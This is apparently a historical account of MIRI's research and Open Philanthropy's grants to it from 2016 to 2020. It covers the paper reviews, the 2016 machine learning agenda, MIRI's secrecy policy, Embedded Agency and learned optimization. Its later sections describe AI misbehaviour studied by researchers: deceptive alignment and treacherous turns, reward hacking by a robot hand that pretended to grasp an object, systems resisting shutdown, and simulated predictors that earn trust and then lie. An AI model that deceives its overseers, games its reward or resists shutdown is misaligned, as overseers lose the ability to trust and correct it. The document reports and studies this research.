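Logical induction was still unpublished when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, had explained in 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. His staff found MIRI's work so hard to judge that they organized a review, and they published their conclusions in September 2016.

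### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. All five belonged to HRAD, with four about logical uncertainty and one about machines that reason about their own proofs. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what the next person MIRI hired might achieve. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on, since he was one of the judges.

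The other three technical advisors were Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher at Google Brain. Two advisors read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous, also reviewed papers. These outside reviewers judged how new, difficult and significant the mathematics was, and the advisors also judged whether it would make AI safer. MIRI had not written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI's agenda mattered. Finally, the staff and advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

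The advisors were well informed but not neutral. Christiano had attended MIRI's first research workshop, while Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against its approach in 2013. All four had also just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant, so they had publicly committed to a different kind of research.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared the total output under review to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

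Most of the advisors did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. MIRI's appeal to donors that year, *MIRI update and fundraising case*, argued that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150. If it were 150 years away, another approach would have time to replace deep learning.

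### What the reviewers read

The paper that impressed its outside reviewer was by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, and it used the proof system HOL. A machine can trust a successor whose proof system is one step weaker than its own, and Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a series of these successively weaker systems in working software. A user who assumes that $n$ enormous sets of a certain kind exist can reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, to a depth that depends on $n$.

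In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself. One advisor thought the work looked like the most impressive they knew of from MIRI, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This advisor expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped. The other advisor considered the work about as promising as most proposals in the field.

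A paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor got the worst reviews. In its setup, a program predicts the results of long computations and gets feedback on each prediction only when the computation finishes. One reviewer pointed out that if the answer to question $n$ arrives $e^n$ steps late, then after a million steps the program has made a million predictions and received only 13 answers. With so little feedback, no method can be sure of predicting as well as the best of several forecasters. The paper therefore assumed that one of the forecasters was ideal, and showed that the program's predictions would eventually converge to that forecaster's.

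An advisor objected that this amounts to assuming that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well, which is most of the problem to be solved. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof, because the published one had gaps. Taylor later posted clarifications.

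The third paper was about how a program's probabilities for mathematical statements should settle over time. One reviewer noted that the paper's algorithm takes double-exponential time. An algorithm that takes $2^{2^n}$ steps, for example, needs about 4 billion for $n=5$ and 18 billion billion for $n=6$. The reviewer liked the general area but wrote of MIRI's researchers, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities."

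An advisor's criticism of the same paper was more relevant to safety. Like the guarantees of logical induction, the paper's guarantee covers only long-run behavior, so a program could satisfy it and still be certain of something false when it has to act. A program that misses many patterns could be safe if it accurately estimates its own uncertainty.

This advisor preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common way of training a program by trial and error. The program estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is typically off by about 1 point in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, so the program overestimates its reward. Double Q-learning reduces this error by choosing an action with one set of estimates and scoring it with another, so that an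 overestimate in the first set doesn't also inflate the score.

### MIRI's predictions

Before anyone outside had read the papers, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions. He published them in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, and they can be compared with what happened:

| Subject of the paper | Chance that an outside reviewer calls it good | "Meh" | Bad | What outside reviewers thought |
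|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressed |
| Probabilities that settle down | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Answers that arrive late | 8% | 57% | 35% | Mostly negative |
| Approximation algorithms (unfinished) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

He correctly expected little enthusiasm, but he gave the paper that got the best review only a 10% chance of a good one. That paper's reviewer worked in an established field and could judge it by known standards and against competing work, while the other reviewers had to decide whether an unfamiliar question was worth asking.

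MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, unless they had time for much longer conversations. If that is true, the reviews are weak evidence. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if the research was valuable and 95% of the time if it was not. Someone who started out at even odds should then lower their estimate only to

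$$\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.95} \approx 46\%.$$

Yudkowsky had gone further in an email before the review. He thought a hard-looking proof in a MIRI result was a sign that the researchers were still "flailing around", and that the benefit came mainly from stating a problem clearly enough for people to see that it was unsolved. A reviewer asked how difficult a result is will have trouble giving credit for a clearly stated problem.

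But this defense would also protect a group whose work was no good. One critic complained that it made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group, and found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing than a review in which Dewey spent over 100 hours on the agenda. Soares attributed much of the trouble to misunderstanding. He said he had listed the two weaker papers as a single result because the interesting part was the conflict between their two natural ways of reasoning about mathematics. Resolving that conflict had led to logical induction. The reviewers had judged each paper separately, and he agreed that neither was very compelling by itself.

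Soares accepted several of the criticisms. He wrote that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematicians had for making precise claims about what a program will do, and he said MIRI would happily use a better one. One advisor expected AI to rely on rules of thumb, and Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that can't work. He thought Q-learning was a good subject, but said machine learning researchers were already well placed to study it.

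He thought two other disagreements explained most of the difference in priorities. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of AI came first. He did not claim that AI developers would have such an understanding by default. So by 2016 MIRI's case did not depend on predicting that people would build advanced AI from theory, but it did depend on some hope of getting them to do so.

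### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that Open Philanthropy's largest grant in the field so far was $5.5 million for Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley.

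Open Philanthropy thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose a figure that would signal its attitude. It remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's research, and several of its reasons for giving had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving an AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others did. MIRI had also supported other early-stage projects, including SPARC. Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they should be paid for it.

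Doubt about the verdict gave Open Philanthropy other reasons to make a grant. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because ordinary funders were unlikely to pay for it. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people working on safety, including some who expected the standard approaches to fail.

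The funder had reservations about MIRI's people as well as its mathematics. It thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It was also concerned that nobody on the research staff except Taylor had much hands-on experience with machine learning, because it believed safety research was likely to work best in close contact with the most advanced systems.

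### Dewey's case for and against

The 2016 report gave the conclusions without most of the reasoning. Dewey published his own reasoning in 2017, before Open Philanthropy's next grant. He had often found it hard to come away from conversations with MIRI with a clear argument, so he wrote down the version that he and Karnofsky found most convincing:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and in many plausible cases people will be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
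2. If its designers have no satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to give the AI disastrously wrong goals.

Dewey agreed that AIXI and other existing theories were inadequate, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description that made them confident in it. These points supported working out such a description first, but he doubted whether HRAD would produce one.

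He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that its theories would apply to early advanced AI. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation of AIXI's way of learning, that might not help anyone predict how the network would fail. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than MIRI was claiming.

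The lack of support from AI researchers also counted against HRAD. Stigma could not easily explain it, because researchers at Berkeley had taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify values and how to make an AI accept correction. Still, Dewey concluded that good work can be ignored, because the few philosophers he knew who had seriously examined MIRI's decision theory thought highly of it, even though it had won few supporters in the profession. But he had no similar group of AI researchers to vouch for HRAD as a whole.

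Given these doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered the estimate to about 10% because he expected other research to make HRAD unnecessary.

### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey's alternative drew heavily on Christiano's writing. In ordinary machine learning, people train a system to produce good results, and it develops its own way of getting them. Dewey suggested training the reasoning directly, so that each step resembles what a person would do or approve of.

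For example, people might train an assistant that manages a company's money. They would approve when it checks the cash balance before a payment, and disapprove when it considers hiding a loss from the auditors. The assistant could then reach a harmful plan only through a series of steps that people would have approved.

The assistant would not need a perfect understanding of its users. In a passage that Dewey quotes, Christiano compares the right interpretation of what people want to the center of a large crater. An AI anywhere in the crater knows enough to ask questions and avoid manipulating the person, and the person's answers bring it closer to the center. Dewey also wanted systems that recognize unfamiliar situations and check with people more often when they are unsure or could do a lot of harm.

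This approach suited the machine learning of the time, and it did not require researchers to formally solve every problem of reasoning in advance. Dewey thought that if more theory did prove necessary, earlier, weaker systems would probably fail in ways that revealed this. He admitted that a treacherous turn would give no such warning.

He was about 75% confident that research of this kind was more promising than HRAD. But little work had been done on it, and learned reasoning might be much harder to make safe in a system far more capable than people. Parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might also be necessary for this approach. The method protects people only if they can recognize a bad step and the steps they see are the ones that lead to the decision.

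Even so, Dewey was "excited to support at least some HRAD work", mainly because hardly anyone else would fund it. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of mattering and won't happen without your money, while another has a 50% chance of mattering but is 90% likely to find another funder. Funding the first has a 10% chance of making a valuable project happen, and funding the second has a 5% chance. (The figures are invented, apart from the first 10%.) However, Dewey most wanted his grants to bring AI researchers into the field, and HRAD did this less than other research did. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether he was wrong about HRAD, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

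### Soares's replies

Soares accepted Dewey's three steps as a decent summary but changed the third. He was worried about early decisions that look minor but are very hard to undo. His example was C, a programming language from the 1970s that marks the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. If the zero is missing, a program can run on into other parts of the computer's memory, and attackers were still exploiting such errors decades later. Soares did not expect every small bug to be catastrophic, and he did not think an AI's code had to be literally proven safe before anyone ran it.

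Soares thought that if a design had a serious flaw, the AI would most likely not work at all. It might also have goals that were obviously wrong, in which case its developers would know not to use it but might not find a solution in a reasonable time. This argument is more modest than Dewey's version. On this view, experiments would expose many of the problems, but work on theory should start early because the solutions may take a long time to find.

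Soares said that Dewey had overemphasized unforeseen problems. MIRI often thought about failures it could foresee, but it did not match each research topic to a specific failure. It studied logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner has to cope with it, and because understanding how an AI reasons should help people direct that reasoning toward the right goal. He thought this would be particularly hard to add late in development.

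Dewey found this confusing, since it seemed to confirm that MIRI was not choosing its topics based on how AI might fail. Soares then listed some failures that did influence MIRI's choices. An AI might look for extreme solutions that its designers never considered. Its goal might match theirs while it was weak but diverge as it grew stronger. It might also have a reason to mislead its programmers. If MIRI had expected very different failures, he said, it would have had different priorities.

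He thought AIXI lacked practical influence because it combines ideas that AI researchers already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through possible moves, and so adds little for someone who knows them. He considered Bayesian probability a better precedent because it helps people justify and understand machine learning methods, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would do the same. Bayesian probability is a fair example of useful theory, but nobody had yet used logical induction for anything.

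Soares did not dispute Dewey's estimate that HRAD was unlikely to apply to early advanced AI. Dewey suspected they might disagree less about this than about whether any other approach could work.

### The larger grants

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had changed its mind about the size of the grant mainly because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was that excited about MIRI's research. Most of its advisors' opinions still left it skeptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an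 endorsement of MIRI's approach.

A critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that the next review would not be more favorable. He lost, and the winner had him send the money to MIRI.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant was by far the largest contribution the institute had received. Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to pay more than half of an organization's costs, partly so that the organization would stay independent.

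| Award date | Amount for general support | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years, in addition to the 2017 grant |
| February 2020 | $6,243,750 | |

These four grants add up to about $13.1 million. The 2019 figure is from Open Philanthropy (2019) and the 2020 figure is from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). In both years, a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against MIRI had changed little. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a project that paid programmers and other technical people to spend a few months retraining for work on AI safety.

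Private donors remained important. Shortly before the first grant, Blake Borgeson gave MIRI $300,000. MIRI called the $500,000 grant its second-largest single contribution to date.

### How far the money steered the research

Open Philanthropy can't have caused MIRI's turn to mathematics, because MIRI made that turn three years before Open Philanthropy first gave it a grant. In 2015 MIRI had an income of $1.6 million without Open Philanthropy's money, so it is unlikely to have chosen its topics to please this funder, whose director and advisors had been telling MIRI since 2012 that they doubted the approach.

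Open Philanthropy did gently push MIRI away from mathematical agent theory. It said in 2016 that it would probably reassess MIRI more thoroughly in two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need to see a stronger case for the theory, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other benefit. MIRI had announced the machine learning work in May 2016, before Open Philanthropy published its review, so the published criticism did not prompt it. The grant was also for general support, so MIRI could decide how to use it.

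A piece of theory persuaded Open Philanthropy to renew its support after only one year. Whatever the funder intended, MIRI's staff could reasonably conclude that a good enough theorem would bring in more money.

The effect on smaller donors is harder to judge. MIRI's fundraisers brought in $597,000 in 2014 and $955,000 in 2015. With four days left, the 2016 fundraiser had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was perhaps 35–60% of what he would have expected. He was concerned that donors might be leaving it to Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, while the critic thought the unfavorable review might have discouraged them.

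Some people donated to MIRI because its kind of research was becoming a smaller share of the field. One first-time donor that year was not convinced by MIRI's agenda, or by anyone else's, and wanted several groups to try different ones. Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI and now worked at Open Philanthropy, commented that he had also donated, for very similar reasons.

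## 2016 to 2020: the choice is revised

Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted that MIRI's theory would help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI. Over the next few years, that came to look more likely, and other researchers began running safety experiments on trained systems. MIRI revised its plans three times between 2016 and 2020, but never made such experiments its main work.

### Results outside MIRI

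The network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained in 2012 won its image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo still searched a tree of moves, as Shannon had proposed for chess, but trained networks selected moves to explore and evaluated positions, two tasks that nobody had managed to program well by hand. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights that had learned to predict the next piece of text. Given a few examples, it could translate sentences or add small numbers, although nobody had trained it specifically for either task.

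Safety research on learning systems grew at the same time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up, and proposed studying such accidents in existing systems. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a backflip is. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, about 900 times in all, while a second network learned to predict those choices and rewarded the robot accordingly.

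At the 2013 strategy meeting, Yudkowsky had asked who was working on goals that nobody could specify by hand, and Steinhardt knew of no one. Now someone was working on them, and the method had visible faults that people could study. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

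Two months after AlphaGo's match, MIRI (2016) announced a second research program, on what to do if techniques like those of current machine learning turned out to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, humanlike abilities. MIRI cited deep learning's recent progress as the reason. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on the program for at least a year. MIRI expected this work to interest machine learning researchers more than logical uncertainty did.

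Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems. The first three are about keeping people involved in a system's decisions, and the rest are about systems that have to work with less supervision:

- Ambiguity: if every training picture of a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every picture without one on a sunny day, a classifier should notice that it can't tell what to call a tank in sunshine, and ask.
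- Imitation: a system that learns to copy a person by fooling a detector has a reason to copy only what the detector can check.
- Informed oversight: someone grading a story may not be able to tell that it is plagiarized, so the system that wrote it should also supply the information needed to judge it.
- Environmental goals: a system told to put a strawberry in the room should not settle for tricking its own camera.
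- Conservative concepts: a system that has seen 100 burritos should make ordinary burritos, even if tiny ones are cheaper and still technically count.
- Low impact: a system building a house for a homeless family should not demolish the neighbors' houses for materials, though it should still improve the family's life.
- Mild optimization: a system should stop once it has achieved its goal fairly well.
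- Instrumental incentives: a system should have no reason to resist being switched off, even if staying on would help it with its task.

Some of the research problems are about different ways to handle the same difficulty. For example, MIRI imagined a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. The robot could detect the ambiguity and ask whether cats are food, or it could use conservative concepts and assume that they are not.

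The agenda was about machine learning, but the method was still mostly theoretical. In MIRI's October 2016 answers to readers, Taylor explained that MIRI typically asked, "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" The capability could be a learning system far more powerful than any that existed, so the research did not require training one.

Taylor's work on mild optimization is a good example. Suppose a system can generate the sorts of plans a person would think of, and one in a million of them would cause a disaster. If the disastrous plan happens to get the highest score, a system that always takes the highest-scoring plan will choose it. Taylor proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the plans. Even if every disastrous plan is in that top fraction, the chance of picking one is at most

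$$\frac{0.000001}{q},$$

which is one in 10,000 when $q$ is 1%. A smaller $q$ gives better plans and a weaker guarantee. The result holds however badly the programmers have designed the score, but they have to know that disasters are rare among the plans the system starts with.

MIRI placed the new agenda between its 2014 agenda and *Concrete Problems*. The 2014 agenda started with the least understood problems, because those seemed likely to take the most work. *Concrete Problems* started with long-term problems that already applied to existing systems.

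### Why the agenda stalled

In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (the initials of the 2016 paper), Taylor (2017) reported slow progress. She had worked out some concrete ideas about ambiguity, but they now looked like a dead end. She and her colleagues had a slightly better way of thinking about many of the other problems, but nothing definite.

She thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about how anyone would solve them. For environmental goals, the argument had been roughly that existing methods were flawed and that humans somehow do better, whereas before logical induction, researchers could sense that some method would work in the long run. The new agenda also covered more of alignment at once, including how to specify a goal, so it involved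 the difficulties of the whole problem.

Another reason was the researchers' own preferences. Taylor wrote that she strongly preferred theory to experiments, though she was not sure this was a good bias for the field as a whole. The 2016 problems were hard to study by theory alone because nobody had a clear mathematical standard for a solution. She officially led the agenda but kept finding other work more worthwhile, including the logical induction paper and a problem about Solomonoff induction. She thought doing that work instead was mostly the right decision, although it had made the official story "somewhat misleading".

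MIRI's own ratings also show little progress on these problems. The staff scored each year's most important results from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), and MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists the scores alongside earlier predictions, which are in brackets here:

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
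| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

Most of the 2016 agenda came under the last two headings. The researchers scored their own work, so the scores are better evidence of what MIRI thought was going well than of what was useful.

When theory alone doesn't solve a problem, researchers can run experiments, as the backflip team did that same year. Taylor instead concluded that the central problems were philosophically hard, and that people would need very different concepts before they could choose the right problems to formalize. She may have been right, but her account also fits the suspicion that MIRI worked on what its mathematicians were good at. In 2013 Yudkowsky had valued the Löbian obstacle partly because it was "crisp and mathy". Three years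 later MIRI tried problems that were less crisp but closer to real AI, and its researchers gradually returned to the crisp ones.

### Shorter timelines

While this work was stalling, MIRI decided that AGI might arrive sooner than it had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that the staff, on average, considered AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. But they disagreed, and as a group they still put a medium-to-high probability on AGI not existing by then.

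AlphaGo was part of the reason. In a few months, it had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. MIRI thought existing methods and a lot of computing power had achieved this with surprisingly few obstacles and without a major new idea, so matching humans at other tasks might also take fewer conceptual breakthroughs. MIRI also noted that AI was attracting more money and talent and that leading groups now openly aimed to build AGI.

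If AGI came soon, it was more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems, and MIRI said this would affect its priorities. On the same day, MIRI (2017) advertised for software engineers to work on projects related to machine learning. MIRI used its engineers mainly to look for an alternative to neural networks rather than to study them.

MIRI (2017) explained the underlying strategy in its December appeal to donors. It worked backward from a good long-term future, asking at each stage what would most likely have led there. The good outcome would need a stable period in which people could make careful decisions, which would first require them to end the immediate danger from AI. MIRI thought they would most likely do this by using an early AGI for a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. To use it safely, its developers would have to understand what problem each part of the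 system was solving and how the parts worked together. MIRI doubted that developers could make most kinds of AGI safe afterwards without years of delay, so it wanted to steer them early toward kinds that people could understand.

The most promising route by this reasoning may still be unlikely to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of aligning an AI that nobody understands and a 30% chance of aligning one that its builders do understand, but only a 10% chance that anyone builds the second kind first. Trying to build the second kind first then works 3% of the time, which makes it the better choice. If the chance of aligning an AI that nobody understands were 5% instead, the second route would be the worse choice. MIRI's strategy therefore depended heavily on its pessimism about opaque systems, and many people who were less pessimistic worked on neural networks.

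### An alternative to gradient descent

In his 2018 update, Nate Soares described the new program in general terms. Its most ambitious part was a search for a new basis for optimization that people could understand and direct from the start. Deep learning relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights to reduce its error. The same procedure works on pictures, text and board games, but nobody decides what any particular weight will represent. Soares did not expect the new approach to classify images soon, but he wanted it to be as widely applicable as gradient descent and easier to align, even if it was slower and less convenient.

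The research program also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without going back to old-fashioned symbolic AI. It ran experiments on alignment problems that Soares considered deeper than any previously put into software. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. In Haskell, a function's "type" describes what it takes in and returns. A function typed as turning one number into another can't ordinarily also send an email, and the compiler checks this before the code runs. Programmers can therefore often work out what part of a program may do without reading all of it, and MIRI wanted this sort of understanding for AI.

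MIRI's recruiting changed too. Its first two engineers were Jesse Liptrap, a former Google employee with a doctorate in mathematics, and Nick Tarleton, formerly the lead architect at a search startup. In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that the Haskell developer Edward Kmett had joined. Applicants no longer needed "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny", in contrast to the "superhero mathematicians" sought in 2012. They did not need experience in machine learning either, though MIRI had particularly wanted it a year earlier. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff in two years and expected a ninth in February. Its annual spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

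MIRI now wrote software to test its ideas, which it had rarely done before 2017. The aim was still deconfusion, and Soares described the work as approaching the same sort of problem from new angles. He warned that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by this either. He said that while working on the new research program he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, the problem of how a machine can trust successors built like itself. The experiments tested MIRI's own small systems, so they could reveal mistakes in its ideas about transparent AI but not much about the networks that companies were training.

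The new estimates of when AGI might arrive can't fully explain the program. Soares said it grew out of ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had, and that Fallenstein had begun an early version around 2015. Soares was also considering one of its directions that year. Shorter timelines made the work more urgent and larger donations made it affordable, but some of the staff already wanted to try something like it before AlphaGo's match.

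### Private by default

Very little of this research is public. In 2017 MIRI kept its exploratory work private, at least until the end of the year, because it might make AGI arrive sooner. By late 2018 most new results were "nondisclosed-by-default", which meant they stayed inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them.

Soares was unsure whether MIRI's insights would also make AI more capable, and he thought that checking whether one was safe to publish could take years. He admitted that this concern mattered less if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone's designs. But he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

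He also thought that secrecy would help the researchers think. He and others had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and people at closed retreats reported thinking more freely. He believed few outsiders would miss the publications, because most were not asking the same questions as MIRI, and those who had read its papers often misunderstood why it was asking them.

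Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder for MIRI to recruit people, get useful outside criticism and show donors that its work was worth supporting. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, and that it could now manage them because it had more money and considered outreach less of its job.

The policy may have reduced a real risk, but it took away outside review, one of the few checks on this kind of research. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had at least been able to read MIRI's papers and find gaps in the proofs. When the new program ran into trouble, hardly anyone outside MIRI could tell whether the idea was bad or the researchers had carried it out badly.

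### Alexei and Emmy

MIRI continued to publish work on agent foundations, including a series of illustrated posts in 2018 that became a paper, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). The paper contrasts two characters, one of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game and, like AIXI, is outside the world he acts on. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself.

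Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and is too small to hold an exact model of it. She also has to think about her own decision as one more event in that world, which causes trouble even for ordinary probability. Suppose she can take $5 or $10 and already knows that she will take the $10. To compare the options, she needs the probability of each outcome $B$ if she takes the $5 (event $A$), which is

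$$P(B \mid A)=\frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

The formula gives no answer, so her knowledge of her own behavior prevents her from evaluating the alternative.

Demski and Garrabrant divided the difficulties into four groups, three of which largely rearranged the 2014 agenda. Decision theory kept its name, and "embedded world-models" covered world-models and logical uncertainty. "Robust delegation" combined trust in smarter successors with learning people's values and accepting correction, two topics that Soares and Fallenstein had kept separate from HRAD.

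MIRI had introduced the fourth group, subsystem alignment, earlier in 2018. A system with one goal may create a part that pursues another. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might build a helper that only tries to make money, and the helper might suggest profitable plans that would destroy the world. Demski and Garrabrant were even more concerned about parts that nobody meant to create. If a search covers a rich enough set of possible programs, the best program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve a goal.

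MIRI's researchers had found a strange form of this problem in Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the evidence. Some of those explanations contain simulated worlds, which might include intelligent beings who want to influence whoever is using the predictions. These beings could predict correctly for a long time to earn trust, then lie when it mattered. Taylor, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant were working on this in early 2017.

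The question of what a search through programs might find applied directly to deep learning, even though nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Training a neural network is also a search through an enormous number of possible programs, and people keep whatever scores well, usually without knowing how it works. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that in theory this was the only kind of optimization anyone knew how to do.

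### The objective a system learns

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which MIRI supported, took up this question. It distinguished the goal people use to train a system from any goal the trained system has. The "base objective" is the score that training tries to increase. Training may produce a network that works by searching through possible plans and choosing the best by some standard of its own. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a "mesa-optimizer" (from a Greek word they gave as the opposite of "meta") and its standard the "mesa-objective". Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever standard happened to produce good scores in training.

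In their example, an agent learns to find the door in a maze and gets 1 point for reaching it. Every door in the training mazes is red. The agent might learn to look for doors, or it might learn to look for red things:

| What the agent reaches | Points from the base objective | Points by a learned standard of "red things" |
|---|---|---|
| A red door (every training maze) | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door | 1 | 0 |
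| A red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

The two standards agree throughout training, so a perfect score on a million mazes can't show which one the agent has learned. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, an agent that had learned to look for red things would still navigate well, but it would go to a chair instead of a door.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that matches what people want. If they want an agent to leave a building where some doors lead to cupboards, rewarding it for reaching any door is an outer failure. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to share the base objective. An agent that is rewarded for reaching a door but learns to walk to a red chair instead is an inner failure. Hubinger and colleagues noted that people might avoid the inner problem if they could reliably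 prevent training from producing mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that are themselves optimizers.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" considers "deceptive alignment" a particularly worrying kind of failure, in which a system might understand the base objective and score well on it only as a means to some other goal. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but it describes how the danger could arise in a trained network without anyone programming a goal.

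Omohundro had started from the idea that advanced AIs would come to act like the rational agents of economics, and Shah had objected that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that a bottle cap can be described as maximizing the goal of behaving like a bottle cap, and agreed that this was useless to know. They defined an optimizer as a system that internally runs a search guided by an objective it represents. A bottle cap holds water in because a person searched for a good design, but the cap itself isn't searching for anything. Unlike the older arguments, theirs therefore depends on evidence about what training produces rather than on a theorem about coherent preferences.

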